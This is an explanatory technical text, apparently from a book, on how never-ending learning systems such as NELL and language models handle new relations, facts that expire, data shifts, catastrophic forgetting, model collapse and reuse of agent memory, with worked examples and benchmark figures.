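OntExt produced 781 candidate relations from 122 of NELL's categories, and about half made sense. Some failures came from NELL's mistakes. NELL had classified pigs and rabbits as condiments, so OntExt proposed a relation in which condiments wear clothing. Only 78% of the category members OntExt worked from were correct, so if errors are independent, both names in a pair are correct only 61% of the time. Other failures came from ambiguous names. OntExt proposed a relation in which magazines bake baked goods, because "time" and "people" are also magazine names.

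The final check by hand was therefore important. A false belief may lead to a few others, but a meaningless relation gives every component a new task with false examples to learn from. OntExt eventually added 62 relations to NELL. Mitchell and colleagues report that NELL then found thousands of pairs of clothes that go together, such as a tuxedo jacket and a tie, which it previously had no way to record.

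A later program, VerbKB, proposed relations on a much larger scale. It grouped 65,000 verbs and verb phrases, which cover 98% of the verb mentions in a large web collection, into 86,000 clusters. Each cluster was a possible relation between two of NELL's categories. NELL's hardware and software could not handle that many relations. At four classifiers each, they would have required 344,000 classifiers, over 80 times NELL's existing number of learning tasks. The team considered letting NELL's Twitter followers choose the most interesting relations. For reliability, a better starting point would be relations that people can check easily and that let the system detect existing errors.

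The clusters could also blur important differences. One cluster grouped "have", "suffer" and "survive" as one relation between people and diseases, but someone who has survived a disease may no longer have it.

Both programs looked for relations between existing categories, so neither could add a category for an unknown kind of thing. Language models can now propose categories. In one set-up in *MOSLD-Bench* (2026), a model receives the names of the known topics and a batch of texts, and has to find and name any new topics. A classifier that never updated usually stayed above 90% accuracy on the known topics. Two versions that learned new topics were only slightly worse on the known ones at the first stage, but the gap later widened for some languages. Anyone who adds a category should therefore retest the old ones.

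### Facts that expire

In 2010, NELL's evaluators counted facts that had once been true as correct. This was reasonable for judging how well NELL read, but a list that mixes current and former coaches will mislead anyone who wants to know who coaches a team now. Knowing when the system found a fact does not help either. In 2017, for example, NELL recorded with high confidence that the footballer Fernando Torres plays for Chelsea, a club he had left years earlier.

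The missing information is the fact's temporal scope. Wijaya, Nakashole and Mitchell (2014), in *CTPs*, define this as the period during which the fact was valid in real life. A learner can store a changing fact as a series of entries

(holder, start, end),

with the current holder's end date left open. When a team appoints a new coach, the learner closes one entry and opens another, and it can still answer questions about the past. Its constraints must take the dates into account too. The rule that a team has only one head coach applies to overlapping periods, so two coaches in different years don't contradict each other.

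Few sentences state both when a fact became true and when it stopped being true, so a learner usually has to infer these dates. In *Coupled temporal scoping of relational facts*, Talukdar, Wijaya and Mitchell (2012) did this by looking for changes in how texts describe a fact over time. Suppose the number of articles connecting a coach with a team in seven successive years is 2, 3, 40, 55, 48, 6 and 4. The coach probably worked there from the third year to the fifth. The few earlier articles may report rumours and the later ones may look back on the coach's time there, so a single mention is weak evidence of a date.

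Talukdar and colleagues dated related facts together, using four kinds of constraint. One period may have to fall within another, as a player's time as captain falls within their time at the club. Two periods may also have to line up, occur in a set order, or not overlap. If articles about a second coach become common in the sixth year, this supports the end date for the first coach. But a wrong date for one fact can also shift the dates of related facts.

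Even without any news, a learner can estimate how likely it is that a fact has expired. If coaches stay for three years on average and are equally likely to leave at any time, the probability that a coach is still in place after t years is

e^(−t/3),

which is 72% after one year, 37% after three and 5% after nine, about as long as NELL ran. If the learner was 95% sure of the coach at the start, its confidence drops below NELL's threshold of 0.9 after about two months. Birthplaces, by contrast, don't need checking for this reason at all. A builder can measure the typical lifetime of each relation and use it to decide which beliefs the system should check again first.

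### Outdated facts in language models

A language model's knowledge comes mostly from text written before a cutoff date, and the model gives no clear sign of which facts have since changed. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on 1,342 facts about who leads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organization or owns a company. Signals of uncertainty were almost useless for finding facts that had changed, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.57. This makes sense, because training data that consistently named a former coach would make a model confident in that answer.

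A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations for changed and unchanged facts scored 0.83 to 0.95. The models cannot contain news from after their cutoffs, so the classifier presumably learned how likely each fact was to have changed. This estimate is still useful for deciding when to look something up. Elbadry and colleagues report that triggering lookups with this signal gave similar accuracy to triggering them with uncertainty, and did so more efficiently.

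Sometimes a model has seen the newer fact and still gives the older one. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) describes evolveQA, a set of questions based on dated reports from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and the World Health Organization. Models were 6% to 31% less accurate on facts that had changed. They often chose the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when answering in their own words. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) presents a benchmark for this kind of conflict and tests, among other remedies, whether mentioning the date in the question leads models to give the newer answer.

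Giving the model documents helps only if they are suitable. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that outdated passages often made models return to older information even when the models had more recent knowledge. In *How often do Answers Change?* (2026), added context improved answers to questions about changing facts but often worsened answers to questions about stable ones. A learner that stores dates can avoid some of these errors by retrieving documents only for facts that are likely to have changed and by telling the model when each document was written.

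A test of updating also needs facts that have stayed the same, because otherwise a system that marked every belief as expired would get a perfect score. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on places that Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform changed, keeps the old answers to check whether models repeat them, and uses places that the reform did not change as controls.

### Shifts in the data

The data can change even if no single item looks unusual. Suppose 10% of the names that a pattern extracts from a website normally fail a type check, but 20% fail after a redesign. The change is visible only in a large enough group of results. Change-point detection compares the k most recent items with the k before them and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain.

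The drawback is a delay, since the recent group has to fill up with new data first. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a change in a rate from p₁ to p₂, each group needs about

k = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

items. A rise from 10% to 20% needs about 200 items, and a rise from 10% to 15% about 680. A builder can run a short comparison for sudden large changes alongside a long one for small changes. A system that repeats a test with a 5% risk on successive groups should expect a false alarm about once in every 20 tests, so an alarm should lead to an investigation and not to automatic retraining.

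During the delay, a never-ending learner may train on bad data. It can avoid this by holding new candidates back until their group has passed the test. A system that works in batches, as NELL did, can do this fairly easily, but it will learn everything a little later.

The right response depends on what has changed. In a covariate shift, the system receives a different mix of inputs, but the right answer for each input stays the same. If a learner starts to read more sports pages, for example, "mayor of X" still indicates a city. The system can give more weight to the training examples that resemble the new inputs. But the right answers can change too. A classifier trained on text from before the web would mistake many later mentions of cookies for food. Methods for adapting to such changes look for features that work on both the old and the new data.

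A detector that monitors only inputs will miss a change in the right answers if the inputs look the same. The builder therefore needs to have people check a new random sample after an alarm, and occasionally even when there has been no alarm.

### Testing a learner over its whole lifetime

Researchers cannot easily use the web to study how a learner responds to change, because they can't control what changes or replay the same years. *Jelly Bean World* (Platanios, Saparov and Mitchell, 2020) therefore introduces an artificial environment for never-ending learning, an endless grid containing items such as jelly beans, onions, bananas and walls. An agent moves around the grid, collecting items for rewards, and is never restarted. The program creates new parts of the grid as the agent approaches them.

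Researchers can change which items exist, where they tend to appear and which ones an agent must collect before it can pick up others. They can also control how far the agent sees and whether objects block its view. Each item has a scent that spreads across the grid, so the agent gets information about distant items, but the scents mix. Most usefully for studying change, researchers can schedule the rewards so that an item worth collecting now may carry a penalty later.

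Standard learning methods did badly. Agents given a fixed reward for jelly beans and a fixed penalty for onions improved for about a million steps, then got worse and eventually collected nothing. Some stayed in areas they had already emptied, and others turned in circles. When Platanios and colleagues swapped the roles of jelly beans and onions every 100,000 steps, the agents had to relearn each task from scratch and in the end could do neither.

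Builders often choose a system's settings, such as how strongly each new experience changes it, by trying several and keeping the best. They can try each one over a whole lifetime in a simulation, but not for a system that will run for years. In *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024) allowed tuning only on the first part of an agent's life. In Jelly Bean World, agents lived for 1.5 million steps, and the rewards for some items alternated between −1 and +2 every 150,000 steps. Tuning used the first 20% of that lifetime, long enough for an agent to experience both sets of rewards once.

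The tuned agents did better than agents with default settings at first, but worse over their whole lives. The tuned learning rate was ten times the default, which presumably sped up early learning but made later learning less stable. Some changes to the learning method reduced the damage. The most effective one in this environment kept the network's weights close to their starting values, but it worsened results in a test with a simulated walking robot.

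These agents learn behaviour and do not store statements, so the results cannot show how fast false beliefs would build up in a knowledge base. But they suggest that a short trial can lead a builder to choose the wrong design. NELL's prototype would also have looked much better after its first 22 iterations than after all 66. A builder who has to choose settings early should include at least one large change in the trial and prefer settings that still work after it, even if learning is slower.

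### Misleading sources

Some pages are wrong from the start, like the casino spam that filled NELL's list of card games. A learner can reduce their influence by estimating how reliable each source is and weighting its statements accordingly. Suppose a statement has a 10% chance of being true before the learner reads anything, and a typical page is five times as likely to make the statement when the statement is true as when it is false. One such page raises the probability to 36%, and three independent pages raise it to 93%. But if two of the pages copied the third, the probability should stay at 36%. The learner therefore needs to recognize copies and limit the combined weight of pages from any one site.

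A source may be reliable on one subject and poor on another, so it is better to estimate its reliability separately for each subject where enough of its statements have been checked. A new source has no record, so its statements can remain candidates until other sources support them. If the learner finds that a source is unreliable, it can use its provenance records to reconsider everything it accepted because of that source.

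The learner should not judge sources by how often they agree with its beliefs. The first websites to report a new coach contradict those beliefs, while sites that nobody has updated for years agree with them. Rewarding agreement would make the learner trust the outdated sites more and make the next change harder for it to accept. To avoid this, people can check a sample of each source's statements against what was true when the source published them, so that a page that correctly named the coach in 2015 still counts as good evidence about that year.

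## How to keep learning in a network's weights

A learner that stores dated statements can record when a team's coach left and add an entry for the successor. A neural network instead stores its knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of weights, and each fact depends on many that also contribute to other facts. A builder cannot look up where the model learned who coaches a team or when that was true, and cannot simply delete the fact.

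Adding a fact is also risky, because a network that trains on something new can abruptly lose what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. According to *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), it happens because the new training changes weights that earlier tasks relied on.

A classifier with three weights can show how learning a new example damages old knowledge. It adds up the weights of the words in a phrase, and a total of 1 means that the phrase names a baked good. The weights for "oatmeal" and "cookies" are both 0.5, so "oatmeal cookies" scores 1. "Persistent" is a new word with a weight of 0, so "persistent cookies", which are browser files, scores 0.5 when it should score 0. If the classifier trains on that phrase alone, the usual method (gradient descent) lowers both of its weights equally, to −0.25 for "persistent" and 0.25 for "cookies".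 The new phrase now scores 0, but "oatmeal cookies" has fallen to 0.75. Other weights would have given both phrases the right score, but the new example contains no information about the old one.

### Replay, penalties and added parameters

Replay mixes old examples into the new training. If the classifier trains on both phrases, it learns weights of about 0.67 for "oatmeal", 0.33 for "cookies" and −0.33 for "persistent", which give both phrases the right score. But the builder has to keep the old data, which grows every year. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) add in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that language models now go through several rounds of different kinds of training, which makes it harder to decide what to replay.

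A penalty on changes to important weights avoids storing old examples. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), minimizes

error on the new data + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old training, Fᵢ estimates how much the old answers depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. "Persistent" played no part in the old phrase, so EWC moves its weight to −0.5 and leaves "cookies" alone. Both phrases then score correctly.

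But suppose the classifier has to learn that "cookies" alone, as a heading on a browser's settings page, should score 0. Now it can only change a weight that matters. If the penalty and the new example count equally, the weight for "cookies" settles at 0.25, and both phrases' scores are wrong by 0.25. Replay would have found the weights that fit both phrases, 1 for "oatmeal" and 0 for "cookies". *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication with the same title as the original, found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting on altered images of handwritten digits but made new tasks slightly harder to learn.

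The builder can also freeze the old weights and train new ones. LoRA, a popular method of this kind, adds a small set of weights alongside the existing ones. Training them takes little compute, but a small set can hold only a limited amount, and Lin and colleagues cite evidence that LoRA forgets less but also learns less. The added weights also accumulate over a long life, and *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) warns that methods which put facts into added parameters scale poorly because they never remove outdated entries.

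Lin and colleagues tried a compromise. They replaced part of one layer in a model of 1.3 billion parameters with a million memory slots, of which the model consults only a few for each word. When the model learns something, training changes only the 500 slots that are most specific to it. The score for each slot is

share of the new text's lookups that use the slot × log((B + 1)/(b + 1)),

where B is a number of batches of ordinary text, here 1,000, and b is how many of them also use the slot. A slot with 2% of the lookups scores zero if all 1,000 batches use it, since changing it could damage almost anything. A slot with 1% of the lookups scores 0.046 if only nine batches use it.

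The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts in sequence. Its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89% when training could change every weight, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with the memory slots. With the slots, the model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other two methods, but a never-ending learner would have to learn far more than 1,000 facts. The method needs a model with such slots, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to models after their main training and also reports little forgetting.

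### Ten years of web pages, month by month

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) came closer to a realistic lifetime by training language models on 114 monthly collections of web pages in order, from May 2013 to July 2024. The runs below used a model with 3 billion parameters and 440 billion tokens (words or parts of words), a quarter of them from the first month. The researchers tuned the settings on the first ten months only, to avoid choosing them with hindsight.

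They compared each monthly version's prediction error on unseen pages with that of a model trained from scratch on all the months together. The figures are differences in the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error. Lower is better, and 0.082 means a perplexity about 8.5% higher.

| Method | Pages from earlier months | Pages from the current month |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.082 | −0.011 |
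| EWC | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| Replay, half of the data new | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Replay, equal share for every month | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Retraining from scratch about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 |

EWC removed about a third of the forgetting but needed extra memory and running time. Replay with half new data removed over 90% of it. Giving every month an equal share preserved old knowledge slightly better but learned new material poorly, as expected when only 1% of the training data is new by the hundredth month. When Li and colleagues also lowered the learning rate over the years, replay with half new data did about as well on old pages as periodic retraining and better on current ones. Retraining took 2.6 times as much computation.

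Replay made results worse where old text was a poor guide. On documentation for current versions of PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, the figure was −0.002 with new data only, 0.032 with half replay and 0.119 with equal shares (lower is better). On mathematics questions, equal shares improved it from 0.030 to −0.025. A builder could therefore benefit from replaying more text on subjects that change slowly, much as a knowledge base can recheck who coaches a team more often than where someone was born.

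Ordinary web data already contain some replay. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six open models on pages collected after each model's knowledge cutoff. About 60% to 70% of the page addresses had appeared in earlier collections, so much of the old content was repeated. On questions drawn from daily news, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 rose by 0.043 for events after the cutoff and by 0.027 for events before it. The models' general abilities hardly changed.

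Many individual answers changed in ways the averages don't show. OLMo2-7B, the model with the largest gains, went from wrong to right on 11.8% of multiple-choice questions about new events and from right to wrong on 6.0%. For old events, the figures were 7.8% and 5.7%, so it lost almost three correct answers for every four it gained. Some of these changes will be due to guessing. Still, anyone monitoring only the total would see a small improvement and miss most of the losses, so a test for forgetting should track individual questions.

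### Twenty facts in a row

Most facts appear on many web pages, but a user may give a correction only once. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 20 invented facts, one at a time. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After the last fact, they asked the model new questions about the first 19. Some required reasoning, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

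The model answered 1% of the questions correctly after training that only repeated each statement, and 46% after training on 24 varied examples of each fact, such as rewordings, questions and consequences. When the researchers instead put the fact in the original model's prompt, it answered 91% correctly, though the marking was more lenient. Forcing successive updates to use separate directions in the weights made no clear difference.

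In a second experiment, the model learned one fact and then ten more. It still answered 44% to 48% of the questions about the first fact when the later ten were taught through varied examples, but only 8% to 9% when they were taught as repeated statements. How the model had learned the first fact made little difference. For someone building such a system, this means that teaching an important fact through varied examples won't protect it if later facts are taught as repeated statements.

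Updates that change the model's behaviour less also tend to do less damage. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that forgetting depends on how far training shifts a model's outputs on the new task. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, shifted them less than training on supplied answers. O'Neill and colleagues saw something similar when they used a copy of the model with the fact in its prompt as the teacher. Retention was 27% to 31% when the student practised on its own answers and 13% when it practised on the teacher's, both well below the 46% from direct training on varied examples.

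A model may retain some knowledge of a fact even when it answers questions about it wrongly. In 54 cases, O'Neill and colleagues' model failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition. In half of these cases, the statement of the fact kept at least 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites earlier findings that a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, can bring back lost abilities. This helps anyone restoring a skill but is a problem for anyone removing a false belief, because a model may stop repeating the belief and still be inclined towards it.

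### Training on a model's own output

NELL's components learned from labels that they had helped to produce. A language model does something similar when its training data include text by earlier models, whether its developers added that text or it came from the web. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) was the first widely known demonstration of the danger, known as model collapse. Over successive generations, models first lose rare content and eventually produce data that barely resemble the original.

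Researchers trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia text. For every block of 64 tokens, the model wrote the next 64, which produced an artificial data set of the same size. The next generation trained on that, and so on for nine generations. When none of the original text was kept, perplexity on real test text rose from 34 by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

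Some of the loss comes from sampling alone. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a rare fact, and each model learns the frequencies in its training data exactly, then writes 1,000 texts to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 1,000 texts mentions the fact, in which case no later generation can recover it. After five generations, the chance that the fact has disappeared is about 73%. Shumailov and colleagues also attribute error to models that cannot represent the data exactly and to training methods that fail to find the best fit.

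### Keeping the original data

Developers can keep the original data when they train on model-generated data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained series of small language models on short children's stories. In each round, the latest model generated a new data set, which either replaced the previous data or was added to it. Test error rose in every set-up when the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when the new data was added. With pictures of faces, the models still got worse when data was added, though more slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

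They also proved a result for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d features. Each round has T examples with noise of variance σ². If each model trains only on its predecessor's output, the expected squared error after n rounds, counting the first on real data, is

n × σ²d/(T − d − 1).

If all the data accumulate, it is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × σ²d/(T − d − 1).

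After five rounds, the factor is 5 if each round's data replace the old data, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + 1/25, or about 1.46, if the data accumulate. It keeps growing with replacement but never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, with accumulation. When data accumulate, those from round n make up 1/n of the total, so their noise has 1/n of its usual effect on the estimate and adds 1/n² as much to the squared error.

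A larger training set alone is not enough. If the set grows at the same rate but contains only the latest model's output, the terms become 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the factor reaches 2.28 after five rounds and grows without limit.

The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that each round adds independent noise. Such noise partly cancels out, but a systematic error, such as misreading "cookies" the same way every time, does not, so the bound doesn't cover it. The bound also doesn't show that the model improves. The factor starts at 1 and rises, so in this setting the model would have done better to stop after the first round.

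*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when real data keep arriving too. A share α of each round's data comes from the previous model, and the task is the simplest one, estimating an average. If α is at most a half, the squared error after t rounds falls roughly as 1/t, as it would with real data alone. Above a half, it falls as 1/t^(2(1 − α)). With 90% synthetic data, halving the squared error takes 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many for real data alone. When α is high, weighting the first round's data more heavily than the rest can work better.

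Amin and colleagues' result on classifiers is closer to NELL's situation, because the previous classifier supplies some of the labels. Choosing the classifier that best fits all the accumulated labels can leave a permanent error once more than half of the new labels are the system's own. The researchers prove that other algorithms can reach the right answer however many labels are synthetic, even if the learner can't tell which ones, but they don't consider how much computation this takes. A learner that records where each label came from can give its own labels less weight.

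How much accumulation helps more complicated models depends on the assumptions. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, provided that the model family meets certain smoothness conditions. They think neural networks roughly meet these conditions. They also constructed model families in which the first model is excellent but the second may fail badly, even though its training set still contains all the original data.

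The position paper *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 publications. Two of its authors had also worked on the reply to Shumailov and colleagues. The paper argues that the catastrophic predictions mostly depend on the assumption that developers delete old data, but that the loss of rare cases is a real threat. Rare cases are especially important in an open environment because designers are most likely to have missed them. It remains unsettled how much real data is enough, and *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed proportions may not be.

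### Filtering with a verifier

Developers usually discard model output that fails some check before training on the rest, and a good check can make self-training improve a model instead of adding noise. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a loop in which a model generates data, a verifier accepts or rejects each item, and the model retrains on the accepted items. They proved that, in linear regression, this loop can bring the model's estimate steadily closer to the value at the centre of the verifier's knowledge, whether or not that value is true.

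Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's value is 9, and the model's first estimate is 13. If each round halves the model's distance from the verifier's value, without noise, the next estimates are 11, 10, 9.5 and 9.25. The error falls from 3 to 1 to 0 in the first two rounds, then rises to 0.5 and 0.75 and approaches 1. A builder who evaluated only the first two rounds would conclude that the loop works perfectly. A stricter verifier makes the estimates approach 9 faster, but they still approach 9.

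The researchers also trained an image generator on just 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. Each time, a verifier trained on 60,000 real images kept only the best 10% for each digit. The generator reached 21.2 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for one trained on all 60,000 images. Quality got much worse without filtering, and with weaker verifiers it either stopped improving early or declined.

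This knowledge came from the verifier, which had learned it from the other 59,500 images, and not from the generator's own 500. A verifier that has learned from the same beliefs as the model can add much less, and Yi and colleagues' result suggests that the loop will then settle on the mistakes that the verifier and the model share. A never-ending learner's verifier therefore needs its own source of evidence.

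### Weights or an external store?

A system can instead keep facts outside the network, in a store that the model searches when it needs them. People can read such a store, see where each entry came from and delete it. Methods that correct one fact by changing a few weights are less convenient. *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) points out that these methods overwrite the old fact without keeping a record of it, and that repeated edits can interfere with one another.

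One item in their benchmark is the title of world's richest person, which changed hands six times between January 2024 and September 2025. A model that knows only the latest holder can't say who held it in between. A store can keep all the dates, but plain retrieval also struggled in their tests, since a search based on similar wording is poor at telling one date from another. Their own system, Chronos, therefore ranks entries by

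α × similarity of meaning + (1 − α) × e^(−Δ/τ),

where Δ is the time between the entry and the period in question, τ sets how fast relevance fades, and α balances the two parts.

Even this is not enough. The entry closest to 20 March 2024 is Bernard Arnault's return to the top on 2 April, 13 days later, but Jeff Bezos held the title on 20 March, having taken it on 5 March. Chronos also sorts the entries by date so that the model can identify who held the title on a given day.

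Searching an external store also takes time. In *WikiBigEdit* (2025), a study of repeated updates to language models, retrieval roughly doubled the time for each pass through the model. Knowledge in the weights requires no search, but each update requires training and then tests for forgetting. A store is therefore better for facts that change often, and weights become more attractive for knowledge that the system uses constantly and rarely has to revise.

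The usual argument for storing knowledge in weights is that they generalize, whereas a stored statement covers only what it states. The evidence for this is mixed. Öncel and colleagues' models improved about as much on questions from articles outside their training data as on questions from articles inside it, so they had not just memorized pages. But after training on repeated statements, O'Neill and colleagues' models could often state a fact without being able to use it. They scored 26 to 28 points higher when an answer only had to state the fact than when it had to reach the right conclusion. After training on varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. A single new fact was better put in the prompt, because the model could then apply the reasoning it already had.

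That reasoning has to be in the weights, as do other skills that no list of statements can capture, such as recognizing an unfamiliar wording. It makes sense to train the weights on skills and stable regularities, and to keep changing facts, exceptions and anything that someone may later retract in the store. NELL divided its knowledge base and its classifiers in a similar way, and a deletion reached the classifiers' training data within days.

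Retraining a large language model from scratch after every deletion costs far too much, so its weights may keep producing a fact long after the store has dropped it. The store therefore needs to record that the fact was withdrawn. If it only deletes the entry, the model will fill the gap from its weights.

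## How to reuse an agent's past experience

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result. Such an agent can learn without any change to the model's weights by saving a record of each task in an external store and, before a new task, searching the store for records that might help. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes a commercial version, a tool from Anthropic that lets an agent create, read, update and delete memory files that persist between conversations.

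Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen has to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. It once failed to heat a tomato because it had not picked the tomato up first. Its store may contain the trajectory of that attempt, which lists everything the agent saw and did, along with the outcome. It may also contain a stored lesson that the model inferred afterwards, such as "do not heat an object unless you are holding it". Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, write the two steps as

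Mₖ₊₁ = Mₖ ∪ {(τₖ, eₖ, yₖ)} and s = φ(H).

Here Mₖ is the store of trajectories before task k, τₖ is the task, eₖ is what the agent saw and did, and yₖ is the outcome. H is a selection from the store, and φ is the step in which a language model reads H and writes the lesson s. The first step only records what happened. In the second, the model has to identify which details mattered and predict when they will matter again, and it can get either wrong.

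A builder therefore has to decide whether to keep trajectories, lessons or both. Trajectories are long and full of details about one setting, such as a kitchen, so the model can read only a few of them before each task. A lesson is short and can combine several attempts, but the model writes it before it receives the next task. Many agents also store a lesson after a single attempt, whereas NELL promoted a candidate belief only if one component gave it a high score or several components proposed it.

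### What stored lessons have achieved

Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, saved its skills as programs it could run again. Reflexion, from the same year, has an agent write down why an attempt failed, and ExpeL derives general rules from many attempts.

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, give each lesson a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. After every task a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, and the agent then draws lessons from successes and failures alike. They tested this on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites such as a shop and a discussion forum:

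| Model | No memory | Past trajectories | Stored lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 46.3% |

Lessons also helped repair software faults, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 54.0% to 57.4%, while trajectories lowered it to 53.4%. Part of the advantage came from failed trajectories, which are poor examples to copy but can provide lessons about what to avoid. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures.

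*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps lessons as separate entries in a list, each with counters for how often the agent marked it as helpful or harmful. One copy of the model attempts the task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third writes them up as new entries, which ordinary code adds to the list. On AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps such as email, this method raised the average score from 42.4% to 59.5%. The agent had no correct answers to learn from, only signals such as whether its code ran. Filling the prompt with worked examples instead gave a score of 46.0%.

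Separate entries avoid a problem with systems in which the model rewrites its whole memory after each task. In one run of Dynamic Cheatsheet, which works this way, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, lower than the 63.7% it achieved with no memory.

These gains depend on good feedback. On a test of labelling financial documents, Zhang and colleagues' agent scored 70.7% without memory. With memory, it scored 76.7% when it could see the right answer after each attempt, but 67.3% when it had to work out for itself what it had done well.

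### Trajectories, lessons or both?

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues compared the options over a longer period. They tested three models with public weights in text-based environments for household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). In each of ten iterations, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory, and the researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on a separate set of 134, 100 or 60 tasks, depending on the benchmark. They ran everything three times.

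Their own method, anti-persistence, stores trajectories but no lessons. Before each task the agent retrieves up to five similar trajectories, and the model may write guidance from them for that task alone. The agent discards the guidance afterwards. It can extract a pattern of actions from past successes, draw up a plan from them, write warnings based on past failures, or just read the trajectories as they are. To choose, it looks at up to ten similar past tasks and gives each option the score

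average past reward + 0.5 × √(log N / n),

where N is the number of past tasks it looks at and n is how many of them used that option. Success earns a reward of 1, less 0.05 if the agent had to call the model to write guidance. The average gives more weight to recent and closely related tasks.

Suppose that among ten equally relevant tasks, the agent read plain trajectories five times and succeeded three times, and wrote warnings twice and succeeded once. Plain trajectories score 0.60 + 0.34 = 0.94, and warnings score 0.45 + 0.54 = 0.99, so the agent tries warnings again. Two attempts are too few to rule them out.

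The table gives the success rates after the tenth iteration, and its last column is anti-persistence. The AutoRefine system scores its stored lessons and regularly deletes the worst.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Reflexion | ExpeL | AutoRefine | Trajectories | Lessons | Both | Temporary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 46.7% | 7.2% | 36.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
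| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 45.3% | 38.0% | 37.3% | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4% | 22.8% | 5.0% | 15.3% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% | 83.7% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 47.3% | 47.3% | 40.7% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2% | 33.9% | 32.8% | 27.8% | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
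| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7% | 98.0% | 96.7% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3% | 50.0% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2% | 44.5% | 51.3% | 43.3% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |
| Average | 40.6% | 52.9% | 45.0% | 46.7% | 53.5% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

Temporary guidance did best in seven of the nine combinations. With Llama on ALFWorld, it raised the success rate from 29.3% to 54.7%, while ExpeL's stored rules lowered it to 7.2%. In the other two combinations, both with Gemma, it scored 0.7 points below Reflexion on ALFWorld and 2.2 points below the combined memory on ScienceWorld. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

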